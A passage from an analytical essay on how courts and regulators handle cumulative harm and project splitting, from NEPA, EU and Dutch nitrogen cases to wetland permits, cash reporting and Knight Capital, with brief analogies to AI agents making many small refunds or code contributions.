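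The 1978 definition of connected actions was also rescinded in 2025, along with the rest of the federal regulations. Some agencies had their own versions. The Federal Highway Administration's rules, for instance, required each project to have logical end points and independent utility, and not to restrict the alternatives for later projects.

### Decisions since the ruling

*Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reviews the 32 substantive NEPA decisions that federal appeals courts issued that year. Agencies won all four cases that involved claims of splitting, but these wins are limited evidence of the ruling's effect. One case, about an Army Corps of Engineers permit, was decided before the ruling. In two others, opponents wanted FERC to study facilities it had no authority over, a state facility in one and a gas turbine in the other.

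Only *Gas Transmission Northwest v. FERC* is much like the Tennessee Gas case. FERC had approved replacement compressors on a pipeline and left them out of its later review of an expansion. The Fifth Circuit accepted that the replacements were a separate project and that FERC had drawn the "manageable line" the Supreme Court requires of agencies (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). A pipeline company might replace ageing compressors without planning to expand, so FERC could perhaps have won under the older tests too.

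Danko and colleagues also report that agencies succeeded in all but one of 13 cases after the ruling, but their list shows 11 outright wins, one partial win and one case with no majority ruling on NEPA. In the other 19 cases they reviewed, agencies won only 11 outright. The improvement is large, but the numbers are small and the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. WilmerHale, which included trial court decisions, found that agencies had won more than 80% of 44 cases by June 2026.

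Several decisions in 2026 also depended on which projects an agency had to assess together. The Ninth Circuit held in *Arizona Mining Reform Coalition v. U.S. Forest Service* that the Forest Service could assess a mine without also assessing a separate housing development. In March, a trial court in Mississippi let an agency exclude speculative projects that were separate in time and place.

Agencies have occasionally lost cases over cumulative effects. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Mulholland*, a Montana court found in March that the Forest Service had wrongly left out a foreseeable project next to the one under review and close to it in time. According to WilmerHale, another Montana ruling that month went against the Bureau of Land Management at an early stage because the bureau had not analysed the cumulative effect of spring grazing on sage grouse. Judge Silberman's preference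 for the cumulative-effects argument now looks sound. But the *Mulholland* court relied on the wording of a type of regulation that agencies have since dropped, so the argument's advantage may not last.

*Chattooga Conservancy v. United States Department of Agriculture*, also from March 2026, comes closest to the general problem of cumulative harm. Environmental groups sued the Forest Service for setting timber sale targets without an environmental review. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (2026), the court held that setting the targets was a complex, years-long process and therefore not a final action it could review. The court also deferred to the Forest Service on the cumulative carbon emissions of particular timber projects. The Forest Service therefore didn't have to assess the nationwide effect on carbon, either when it set the targets or when it approved individual projects.

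FERC has gone further than any of these rulings required. *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* (Anchondo and Farah, June 2026) reported that the commission was cutting back its cumulative reviews and that its head described this as a response to the Supreme Court.

### How much one reviewer should study

Supporters of the 2025 ruling argue that a review needs a limit. A railway leads to more oil wells, which supply refineries, which supply cars, and a railway regulator has no special knowledge of any of them. Every extra topic also gives opponents another reason to sue. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* complains that lower courts had turned a purely procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating major projects. The complaint has some merit, given how long impact statements take.

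The critics reply that a reviewer confined to one piece can't see the total harm. The justices assumed that other authorities would review the drilling and refining, but gave no evidence for this, according to Kranz and Perls. Most federal environmental laws regulate one source or one pollutant at a time, and some of the other projects may be exempt from review. The total harm could then go unexamined even if every authority does its job.

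Paterson (2026) argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that agencies no longer need to divide a project physically, because they can achieve the same effect by relying on the limits of their own authority. The main example is Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline from Canada's tar sands. In 2014 the State Department estimated that tar-sands crude caused about 17% more greenhouse gas emissions per barrel over its life cycle than average American crude. The 2025 ruling would have made that analysis optional.

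Much of this disagreement is about whether the reviewing agency could have acted on the information. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (2025) argues that the scope of a review should follow from what the agency has to consider in its decision, and that Sotomayor developed this point better than the majority. If Sotomayor was right about the Board's powers, a study of distant refineries would not have changed the Board's decision. That objection fails for Tennessee Gas, where the added review would have covered only three other applications from the same company. FERC had authority over all four projects and could have required changes to those it had not yet approved.

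For that reason, I think courts' deference to agencies on what counts as one project weakens the rule against splitting more than the holding on separate projects does. An agency under pressure to finish quickly has a reason to define its projects narrowly, just as an applicant has a reason to choose a small study area. Courts used to be a stronger check on that. WilmerHale reports that some judges now infer where an agency drew the line around a project, even if the agency never explained it, and then defer to that inferred line.

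The retailer is in much the same position as FERC was in 2012, and can't plausibly say that the other thirty-nine refunds are not its responsibility. The owner of one coding agent is more like the Surface Transportation Board, because the owner has no power over the other 999 contributions. Requiring the owner to study them would achieve little unless someone could also limit the total.

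## European, British and Canadian court cases on cumulative harm

American courts now largely let agencies decide which projects to review together. The European Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, has gone further by examining the thresholds that exempt small projects from review. A threshold may be unlawful if many projects can each stay below it and together do serious damage.

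### Ireland's thresholds

The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999), usually called *Commission v Ireland*. A 1985 EU directive required countries to assess any project likely to have significant effects on the environment because of, among other things, its nature, size or location. For many types of project, countries could set thresholds to decide which ones needed an assessment. Ireland set some of its thresholds by area alone:

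| Activity | Threshold | What happened below it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peat extraction | 50 hectares | Nobody had ever assessed a peat project, although machines had greatly increased small-scale extraction |
| Planting new forest | 70 hectares | Neighbouring developers could each plant up to the threshold |
| Land reclamation | 100 hectares | Landowners cleared 59 sites in the Burren, 256 hectares in all |

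The Burren is a limestone region in County Clare with rare plants and many ancient remains. Landowners there bulldozed the rock and sowed grass at sites averaging about four hectares. Ireland argued that losing some 250 hectares was insignificant in an area of 30,000. The same comparison of a small loss with a large total weakened many American and Canadian assessments.

The forestry rule was more thorough than the other two because it kept a running total, adding any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But each total covered only one applicant, so several developers could plant an entire protected bog between them without an assessment if each stayed within 70 hectares. A rule like this would catch the forty refunds to one customer, but not the thousand code contributions from different owners.

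Ireland also argued that nobody had proved any misuse of the thresholds. The judges held that no such proof was needed, because the directive was meant to prevent damage and the fault was in the wording of the Irish law. A country could exempt a whole type of project in advance only if all the exempted projects, viewed together, were unlikely to have significant effects. Ireland's thresholds for peat, forestry and land reclamation failed this test. The judges also faulted the thresholds for ignoring location, since even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place.

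The European Commission lost on one point because it had not shown that keeping more sheep was a "project" under the directive. The duty to add up effects therefore did not apply, however large the total. The Commission had shown that sheep farming had grown without restraint, and it said overgrazing was degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland.

Ireland later lowered its thresholds for forestry and peat, according to a summary of the regulations on Land Portal. But at least fifteen years after the judgment, the European Commission referred Ireland to the court again over peat extraction.

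### A ring road, an oil search and a hotel

The Irish case was about legislation, but the court has applied the same reasoning to single developers. Madrid's city council wanted to rebuild almost all of the M-30 ring road, much of it in tunnels. According to the judgment in InforMEA's *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid*, the council divided the scheme into 15 sub-projects. Regional rules required an assessment for work on more than five kilometres of road, and only one of the sub-projects exceeded that length.

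The council denied intending to avoid the directive and said the work would reduce congestion. Some estimates put the increase in traffic at nearly 25%. In July 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that a project could not be split to get round the directive, and that expected benefits were no reason to skip an assessment. It told the Madrid court to decide whether the sub-projects belonged together by looking at how close and how similar they were, and how they interacted.

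These criteria differ from the American test of whether each part would be worth building alone. A single tunnel on the M-30 might well have been useful without the other fourteen sub-projects, and Madrid could have argued that in its defence in an American court. Under the European criteria, the tunnels' position on one road and their combined effect on traffic favoured assessing them together.

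The Madrid court then ruled against several of the tunnel sections, as Carnero González (2008) told the European Commission in *Beslissing van de Juzgado de lo Contencioso-Administrativo de Madrid*. The ruling made little practical difference because, as Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* notes, the road was almost complete by then.

Italian law limited each permit to search for oil and gas to 750 square kilometres. Global Petroleum, an Australian company, applied for four adjoining permits off the coast of Puglia, each slightly under the limit. The region objected that this was one project of nearly 3,000 square kilometres. In *Regione Puglia* (2022), the European Court of Justice ruled that one company could hold several adjoining permits, subject to conditions. But the environmental assessment had to cover the cumulative effect of all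 four searches, because the company planned to fire compressed air at the seabed and the noise could harm marine life.

Stangl was not surprised by the ruling on permits, since the EU's oil and gas directive leaves countries much discretion (*‘Salami Slicing’ of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive*). The result also makes sense for agents. A retailer may have good reasons to let its agent make refunds in small amounts, and it can still add them up when deciding whether a person should review them.

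A threshold can also be so high that few projects reach it. In Austria, an urban development needed an environmental impact assessment only if it covered at least 15 hectares and had more than 150,000 square metres of floor space. WertInvest, a company, wanted to replace a hotel in the historic centre of Vienna, a World Heritage Site, with a complex that had 89,000 square metres of floor space on 1.55 hectares. According to the European Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *The requirement to carry out an environmental impact assessment* (2023), thresholds that high exempt most urban projects in practice, and a country that uses thresholds must take account of factors such as location.

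The court also barred cities from issuing building permits for parts of a larger development before finishing any required assessment. This rule addresses the problem in San Antonio, where building both ends of an expressway would have determined the route through the middle. An Austrian court later ordered an assessment of the latest version of the Vienna project, and Vindobona's *Heumarkt Project and UNESCO* reports that the investor planned to appeal.

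### The Dutch nitrogen programme

The Netherlands tried to control a total directly. Its programme had small-source limits, a register and a ceiling, and it still failed in court.

Ammonia from manure and nitrogen oxides from traffic and industry settle on the land, where they fertilise the soil and make it more acidic. Plants that depend on nutrient-poor soil then decline. Scientists have estimated a critical load for each type of habitat, the yearly amount of nitrogen above which lasting damage becomes a risk. Nitrogen exceeded the critical load in 118 of the country's 162 sites in Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected areas.

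The EU's Habitats Directive is stricter than the directive on environmental assessment. Under it, authorities may normally approve a project only if they are certain that it will not harm a protected site, alone or in combination with other projects. If a bog already receives too much nitrogen, it is hard to be certain that a farm adding more will not harm it.

In July 2015 the government introduced a programme, known as the PAS from its Dutch initials, to protect these sites and make room for new activity at the same time. It relied on a forecast that nitrogen deposition would fall, because of cleaner barns and other measures. Half of the expected fall was available to new or expanding businesses. The judgment published by Omgevingsweb gives these limits, measured in moles of nitrogen per hectare per year (one mole is 14 grams):

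| Nitrogen added to a protected habitat | What the business had to do |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 0.05 mol | Nothing |
| 0.05 to 1 mol | Notify the authorities in certain cases, but no permit |
| More than 1 mol | Get a permit, with any increase taken from the room set aside for development |

The limits were very small. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, whose opinions advise the European Court of Justice but do not bind it, calculated in an opinion on BAILII that 1 mol of nitrogen was about 0.2% of the critical load for a living raised bog. But that load is only 7 kilograms, or 500 mol, so 500 activities at the 1 mol limit would use it up even if no other nitrogen reached the bog.

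The programme had a safeguard against this. Its AERIUS software calculated how much each activity would add and tracked the room left at each site. When 5% or less of the room for small activities remained on a hectare, the limit for that site dropped automatically from 1 mol to 0.05. Kokott described this as protection against "death by a thousand cuts".

The programme lacked a sound basis for its ceiling. Suppose a bog can tolerate 500 mol a year and receives 1,500. The government forecasts a fall of 100 and gives 50 of it to new farms. If the forecast is right, the bog will receive 1,450 mol, which is less than before but still almost three times what it can tolerate. If the fall doesn't happen, the bog will receive 1,550. The register would show in both cases that every farm had stayed within the available room.

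Officials expected the programme's measures to reduce ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotonnes a year by 2020, but counted only 6.4 to leave a safety margin. Such a margin helps if the measures work less well than expected, but is less useful if nobody has carried them out yet, or if they reduce nitrogen in one place while a new farm adds it in another.

### What the courts decided about nitrogen

Environmental groups challenged permits for six farms in the south of the Netherlands, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, asked the European Court of Justice for guidance. In November 2018 the European judges accepted in principle that a whole programme could be assessed at once, which they thought was a better way to examine cumulative effects than looking at one farm at a time. They would also allow exemptions for small sources. But the assessment had to leave no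 reasonable scientific doubt that the protected sites would be safe, and it could not rely on future benefits that were still uncertain.

Kokott's opinion would have gone further, allowing a fall in nitrogen to make room for new farms only once the total was already low enough not to harm the site. Under that test, the bog in the example would have no room for new farms even if the forecast came true.

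The judges also held that spreading manure or grazing cattle near a protected site could count as a project under the Habitats Directive, which closes part of the gap that had left out Irish sheep farming. Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case* quotes the court's rule on when recurring activities need new approval. An activity approved before the directive applied can count as one continuing project, and need no new approval, if it has a common purpose and continues in the same place under the same conditions. If the farmer changes the location or method, it may become a new project.

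In May 2019 the Council of State ruled that the programme broke the Habitats Directive. The law firm Stibbe's *The impact of the Division’s PAN decision* explains that the government had counted measures that were not yet in force or had not yet shown results. It also could not establish their effect on each one-hectare block of land, the scale at which the software calculated the harm. The government had also used conservation work to justify new emissions without separating out the work it was already required to do at the sites.

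The ruling ended the small-source exemption along with the rest of the programme, so more than 3,300 activities that had only been notified now needed authorisation. Permits that were already final remained valid, but DutchNews' *Nitrogen emission failings may hit 18,000 building projects* (2019) reports an early estimate by the newspaper NRC that the ruling might hold up 18,000 other projects. Uylenburg, in *The Nitrogen Approach Program/PAS*, a presentation from inside the Council of State, observes that the Dutch judges received less of the blame for the social consequences because they had asked the European court first.

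### The Netherlands since 2019

The courts have rejected or restricted later attempts to restart permits. In November 2022 the Council of State threw out an exemption for construction work, and the energy minister warned that this would delay wind turbines too (DutchNews, 2022). In December 2024 it restricted "internal netting", which had let farmers avoid needing a permit by setting the emissions of old barns against those of new ones. The change also covers activities started since 2020 (Stibbe, *Netherlands further locked in*). In January 2025, in a case brought by Greenpeace, judges ordered the state to cut nitrogen in the most vulnerable habitats or face a €10 million fine in 2030. The minister was unhappy with the ruling (DutchNews, *Dutch government considers appeal after losing nitrogen case*, 2025).

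The businesses that had followed the old rules were left with an uncertain legal status. DutchNews (2025) reported that there were around 2,500, mostly livestock farms. The authorities had told them they needed no permit as long as they monitored and reported their extra nitrogen. In 2026 the Landsadvocaat, the Dutch state's lawyer, was still advising on whether a general amnesty for them would be legal.

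The main dispute now is over a new lower limit. Wynia's Week's *Wat bezielt de malle Raad van State in het stikstofdrama*, a column hostile to the Council of State, puts the current limit at 0.005 mol, or 0.07 grams, per hectare per year. The government wants to raise it to 1 mol, 200 times as much. A note to parliament on Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's publications site, cites an expert opinion by Professor Petersen that the model cannot reliably distinguish amounts below 1 mol from zero or trace them to a particular source.

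A limit based on what a model can calculate has some precedent. According to DutchNews' *Council of State rejects call for stricter nitrogen limits on construction projects* (2023), the Council of State accepted in 2023 that applicants need not trace nitrogen further than 25 kilometres from its source, because identifying sources beyond that was too complicated. Petersen may well be right about the model, but the combined nitrogen from 500 such farms could still be harmful even if 0.9 mol cannot be traced to any one of them. If permits stop counting these amounts, something else has to limit them, such as a general cut in emissions from livestock.

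Germany has a more generous limit but counts more strictly against it. Kokott cites rulings in which German courts treated an addition of up to 3% of the critical load as insignificant where a habitat is already heavily overloaded. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Press release no. 38/2019* (2019), on a case about one site, the addition must include all projects since the site gained protection in December 2004. Together, the rulings suggest that new projects share a single 3% allowance. For the raised bog, that allowance would be 15 mol.

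By 2026 the Netherlands still had no lasting replacement for the PAS. In June the Directoraat-Generaal Landelijk Gebied en Stikstof (2026), the ministry's department for rural areas and nitrogen, promised an emergency bill in October 2026, new rules for zones in January 2027, and a legally sound lower limit by the end of 2027.

The court rulings rested on the lack of proof that the total was safe, not on a finding that the exempted farms had damaged a particular bog. The businesses bore much of the burden of that uncertainty. A retailer that raises its agent's refund allowance because next year's model should make fewer mistakes is also relying on a reduction that has not happened yet. However, the retailer can correct the allowance in an afternoon, whereas 2,500 farmers had to be told that their barns were illegal.

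### One project or two in British law

British rules on environmental assessment came from the same EU directive and remained in force after Britain left the EU. British judges have mostly considered whether two developments are one project or two projects with cumulative effects.

Treating developments as one project or two mainly changes when they are assessed. If a road and a housing estate are one project, the developer must assess both before building either. If they are two, the road can go ahead once its own assessment has covered the reasonably foreseeable combined effects, and the estate gets a fuller assessment later. The classification matters most when each part is below the threshold for assessment, because treating them separately may mean that neither is assessed.

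In *Larkfleet v South Kesteven* (2015), the Court of Appeal considered a relief road at Grantham in Lincolnshire that would also serve a planned housing development. A rival developer argued that the road and the housing were a single project. The judges disagreed, because the town needed the road to relieve traffic whether or not the houses were built. Lord Justice Sales said that cumulative effects alone do not turn two projects into one. Those effects still have to be assessed, so treating the road and the houses as separate projects was not meant to conceal them.

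In *Wingfield v Canterbury* (2019), the High Court collected four factors from earlier cases:

| Factor | What points to a single project |
| --- | --- |
| Ownership | The same person owns or promotes both sites |
| Timing of decisions | The same committee decides both applications together, using linked reports |
| Functional interdependence | One part could not work without the other |
| Independent justification | Neither part would go ahead on its own merits |

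None of the factors is decisive. The local authority weighs them, and a court will normally intervene only if the authority has misunderstood the law or reached an unreasonable conclusion. On these factors, the forty office-chair refunds would almost certainly be one project, since the same agent made them one after another and only to reach $2,000. The twenty wrong refunds a day share little besides an owner, so they would count as separate projects, but the retailer would still have to consider their cumulative effects.

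The Court of Appeal found an error of this kind in *Ashchurch Rural Parish Council v Tewkesbury* (2023). Tewkesbury's council had approved a road bridge over a railway in Gloucestershire to open up land for new housing. The bridge would have no connecting roads until the houses were built. Government money was available for a limited time, and the council wanted to approve the bridge before the housing plans were ready.

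Planning officers advised councillors to give weight to the benefits of the future housing but leave its possible harms for later. The judges held that the council could not count the benefits without also considering the harms. The council had also decided that the bridge needed no environmental assessment without properly asking whether it was part of a larger project. The US Forest Service had made much the same mistake in *Thomas v. Peterson*, when it used future timber sales to justify a road but called those sales too uncertain to assess.

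### Carbon from new roads

The British distinction works less well for carbon dioxide, which affects the climate in the same way wherever it is released. In *Boswell v Secretary of State for Transport*, the environmental campaigner Andrew Boswell challenged the approval of three schemes on the A47 road in Norfolk. The transport secretary had compared each scheme's emissions with the UK's carbon budgets, which are five-year legal limits on national emissions. Boswell argued that the secretary should also have added the three schemes' emissions together.

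The High Court rejected the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024. There was no agreed level at which a scheme's emissions became significant, and no obvious local area within which to add emissions up. It was therefore largely up to the minister to decide how to judge them, and the minister could lawfully compare each scheme's emissions with the national budget.

Almost any road's emissions look trivial compared with a carbon budget of 965 million tonnes for 2033 to 2037. Adding together the emissions from three schemes would hardly have changed that, which is a weakness in Boswell's argument too.

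The government argues that it has a legal duty to keep the whole country within the budget and can offset emissions from roads with cuts elsewhere. That is a reasonable division of work if someone actually keeps the total within the budget, but it also means that a review of a single road will almost never find a carbon problem. An earlier challenge to the whole national road programme failed in 2021, when the High Court held that the minister had taken adequate account of carbon. Neither ruling required the government to use the roads' combined emissions to decide which roads to build, though it remained free to add them up.

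### A treaty right worn away by permits

In *Yahey v British Columbia* (2021), the cumulative harm was itself the legal wrong. Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in north-eastern British Columbia, are party to Treaty 8, an 1899 agreement with the Crown. The treaty promised that they could keep hunting, trapping and fishing, except on land "taken up" from time to time for purposes such as settlement, mining and lumbering.

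Over the following century the province authorised oil and gas wells, pipelines, roads, logging and other development, one decision after another. By 2018, about 85% of the community's claim area of some 38,000 square kilometres was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, and about 91% was within 500 metres. These figures include land that industry had not cleared, since even a narrow road puts a strip on either side within those distances. The judge also heard community members describe places where they could no longer hunt or trap, and heard evidence that caribou and other animals had declined.

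The province argued in effect that it had not infringed the treaty as long as some meaningful ability to hunt, trap and fish remained. After a trial of about 160 days, Justice Emily Burke rejected that test as too demanding and held it was enough that development had significantly diminished the community's ability to exercise its rights in its traditional territory. She found that the province had no adequate system for assessing cumulative effects on those rights, and that officials had kept issuing permits despite years of warnings.

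She did not have to identify which permit went too far, because one defendant had issued or authorised all the permits and the treaty protected the community's way of life against their combined effect. Many complaints about cumulative harm fail on this point because each permit holder can argue, like the bottling company on the trout river, that its own share makes no difference.

The court declared that the province had infringed the treaty and could not go on authorising activities that added to the infringement. It suspended that prohibition for six months so the two sides could negotiate how to manage cumulative effects. The province did not appeal, and in October 2021 the two sides reached an interim agreement. It provided C$65 million, mostly for restoring land and supporting cultural activities, and let 195 previously approved projects go ahead.

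A fuller agreement followed in January 2023. It set up a C$200 million restoration fund, protected some areas from development, and limited new oil and gas disturbance in the claim area to 750 hectares a year. British Columbia also made agreements with neighbouring Treaty 8 nations. In Alberta, Duncan's First Nation had started a similar case against the province in 2022.

The 750-hectare limit resets every January, much as Apple's privacy allowance reset every day, so it slows the damage but does not cap the total. Ten years at the limit would disturb another 7,500 hectares. The land will recover only if restoration outpaces new disturbance, and damaged boreal forest can take decades to grow back.

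### What makes courts add harms together

The courts in these cases relied on three reasons for adding harms together. The first is **common purpose**, which matters most in the British single-project cases. It suits a single developer or deployer, because the evidence is usually in that party's own plans and records. It is of little use for small, unrelated harms.

In the Irish and Dutch cases, the main reason for adding effects together was a **shared receptor**. The peat companies were draining the same kind of bog, and the farmers were adding nitrogen to the same site, whether or not they knew of each other. A shared-receptor test covers crowding, which a common-purpose test misses. It also needs much more information, because somebody has to know everything that reaches the receptor and how much it can take. The Dutch experience shows that little room is left for new activity once a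 receptor is past its limit. The schemes in the A47 case also shared a receptor, the atmosphere, but that alone did not oblige the minister to add their effects together.

In *Yahey*, the community that suffered the harm had a legal right, which gave the court a standard to measure the total harm against and gave the community a way to force a remedy. But the case took six years from the first filing to judgment, and most of the damage had been done before it began. Volunteers on a software project have no comparable right to be free of a thousand code contributions. They can refuse to accept any more, but they would have no obvious claim against the thousand owners of the agents for the hours already lost.

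## Rules that count small actions in total

A court hearing a case like *Yahey* adds up small harms only after most of the damage is done. A rule can instead require someone to keep a total from the start, which avoids arguing each time about which actions belong together. Three American rules do this for wetlands, cash and share trading. The European Union has considered a different approach for chemicals, where nobody can keep a total.

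| Rule | Unit | Window | Whose actions count together | Ceiling | Who keeps the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General permits for filling wetlands | Acres and number of uses | Up to five years | Everyone who uses the same permit in a region | "Minimal" harm | Army Corps of Engineers, partly by estimate |
| Cash reporting | Dollars in cash | One business day | One person's transactions at one bank | $10,000, then a report | The bank |
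| Market access rule | Dollars of credit or capital | No fixed period | One customer's orders, and all of the broker's | Set by the broker, then a block | The broker |
| Mixture factor (proposed) | Exposure as a share of the safe level | None | Nobody's | Each chemical's limit divided by a fixed number | Nobody |

### General permits for filling wetlands

Anyone who wants to put soil or rock into protected American waters or wetlands needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. For small, routine jobs, the Corps issues general permits, which approve a category of activity in advance. Section 404(e) of the Clean Water Act allows this only if the activities are similar and do minimal harm, both separately and cumulatively. A general permit can last no more than five years.

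The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) contains the current set of 57 national permits, which run from March 2026 to March 2031 and cover activities such as building housing, boat ramps and power lines. Many limit each project to half an acre of lost water or wetland. Developers have a good reason to stay within the limit, because approval under a nationwide permit took an average of 55 days in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with 253 days for an individual permit. In 2023, 74% of the approvals for filling affected less than a tenth of an acre.

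A half-acre limit doesn't restrict the number of projects, so the Corps also has to consider the combined effect of everyone who uses a permit in the same region during the permit's five-year term, even if the users are unconnected. Headquarters estimates this effect for the whole country, and division engineers estimate it for each state or district. A district engineer briefly considers it again whenever a developer gives notice of a project. If the total harm seems close to exceeding minimal harm, the Corps can suspend or revoke the permit in that region.

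"Minimal" has no fixed acreage. The district engineer also chooses the region, which may be a single lake, a watershed or a whole state, and the same loss looks much smaller in a larger region.

The total is also incomplete, because developers can use some of the permits without telling the Corps. Many commenters on the draft wanted developers to report every project. The Corps replied that section 404(e) "does not mandate that the Corps track all NWP [nationwide permit] activities". The Corps records the acreage and any required compensation for the roughly 25,000 notices and voluntary requests it evaluates each year. It estimates the rest, and its published estimates combine temporary damage with permanent loss.

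When a power line crosses streams or wetlands at distant points, the Corps treats each crossing as a separate project with its own half-acre limit, so a line with 100 such crossings could destroy up to 50 acres. Developers generally have to notify the Corps only if a crossing destroys more than a tenth of an acre. If every crossing stayed at or below that threshold, and no other condition required notice, the line could destroy up to 10 acres without the Corps being notified.

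Critics say that counting each crossing separately splits one project into many. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers accepts that a line needs all its crossings, but argues that they mostly affect different waters, so each stream loses little. That reasoning works for harm to a single stream, but less well for harm to a bird that nests in wetlands along the whole route. If any crossing requires notice, however, the developer must list all of them, and the engineer then considers their combined effect.

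Someone suggested that the Corps audit a sample of projects every year and publish the results. The Corps answered that developers with written approval must certify that they have complied, and that its staff inspect some sites. Nobody can tell from these certifications and inspections whether losses have been minimal, or could tell from the older Californian permits whether total wetland area had grown or shrunk.

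### Cash reports

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The reports are meant to help investigators find drug traffickers, fraudsters and others who deal in cash. A bank must add up all the cash it knows one person has deposited at any of its branches during a business day, and separately add up the cash withdrawn. If someone deposits $4,000 at each of three branches on the same day, the bank must therefore file a report, though it can still accept the deposits.

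A person could stay under the threshold by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, or by taking $6,000 to each of two banks on the same day. Congress therefore made it a crime to split transactions in order to avoid a report, even if the money was obtained legally. The offence depends on purpose, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 of takings every evening commits no offence.

That test would not work well for agents. The refund agent made its forty small refunds without intent to evade review. A longer window would catch those refunds regardless of intent.

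The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions has become much stricter because the Treasury has never adjusted it for inflation since setting it in 1972. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the equivalent amount in 2023 was about $72,880. The number of reports had grown by about 62% since 2002, and banks and other institutions filed roughly 167 million of them in ten years. The GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number by at least 90% in every year since 2014. It also recommended clearer instructions on when to add transactions together.

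GAO found that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of these reports, according to the law firm Orrick's (2026) summary of a June 2026 letter from two members of Congress. About 21.5 million were filed in 2025, according to the letter. At that rate, investigators would open about 1.2 million of them and leave about 20 million unread.

The IRS, the federal tax agency, presents the reports as more useful than that. In nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in fiscal year 2025, the main suspect had been the subject of a cash report. But people who handle a lot of cash will have such reports on file whether or not the reports help to catch them. The share of investigations that began with a bank filing is a better measure of the reports' usefulness. That share was 11.7%, which includes investigations that began with banks' separate reports of suspicious activity.

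An unread report may still deter a launderer or become useful years later, and nobody can know in advance which reports investigators will need. Still, people would be unlikely to consider cutting nine-tenths of the reports if most of them were useful. The bank's total is accurate, but exceeding the limit only produces a report, and there are far too many reports for the people who are supposed to read them.

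Congress may raise the threshold. The January 2026 text of the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would set it at $30,000 and update it every five years. The bill reached the full House in March (U.S. Congress, *H. R. 1799*, 2026). In *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, Roland (2026) reported in July that the head of FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, had said the Treasury might also act. FinCEN had left the change out of a related proposal.

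The Treasury has lowered the reporting threshold in areas where it expects more crime. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires certain money services businesses along the south-west border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. A single national threshold ignores location, which is what the European Court of Justice faulted Ireland for doing. The lower threshold along the border will also increase the number of reports that someone has to read.

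### Ceilings on a trader's exposure

A broker's computers send orders to a stock exchange too quickly for anyone to approve each one. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted the market access rule to control the resulting risk. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must check orders automatically before sending them. Some checks apply to single orders, such as limits on price and size, and others apply to totals. The broker must set a credit or capital ceiling for each customer and for itself, and its systems must block any order that would push the total over a ceiling.

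The best-known failure under this rule happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight then handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. Power Peg, an old program on the router, had once done this using a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the program when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

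In July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers. The new program used the same switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly. On the eighth, the switch started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending out orders after it had already filled the incoming ones.

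The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. The average trade was for about 100 shares and cost Knight about $115, which would hardly stand out in a check of individual trades.

Knight had a limit that should have stopped this. Trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order went into a special account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to the router. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

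Knight's staff had chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the opening, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which started Power Peg on those as well.

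Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that fault but didn't consider whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other causes.

Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule had been fully in force for eight months when the failure occurred, so the rule alone was not enough to prevent it. But the failure is good evidence for the kind of ceiling the rule required. Knight already had software that automatically shut down some of its other trading strategies when they exceeded their limits, and a similar connection to the router could have ended the episode almost at once.

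The rule's effect at other brokers is harder to judge, because the Knight case doesn't show how many similar losses they have avoided. The rule also has each broker count only its own exposure. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other traders bought and sold at distorted prices. If ten brokers each stayed within their ceilings but sold the same shares at once, none of their totals would include the combined effect on the price.

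### A safety margin for chemical mixtures

A river may contain traces of hundreds of chemicals from hundreds of companies. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, mostly deals with the risks of one substance at a time. Regulators can't add up the exposures of every fish or person, because nobody knows all the chemicals each one will encounter. A mixture factor would instead divide the acceptable exposure to each chemical by a fixed number, to leave room for the others. HEAL, an alliance of health groups, favours it as a simple way to account for combined exposure.

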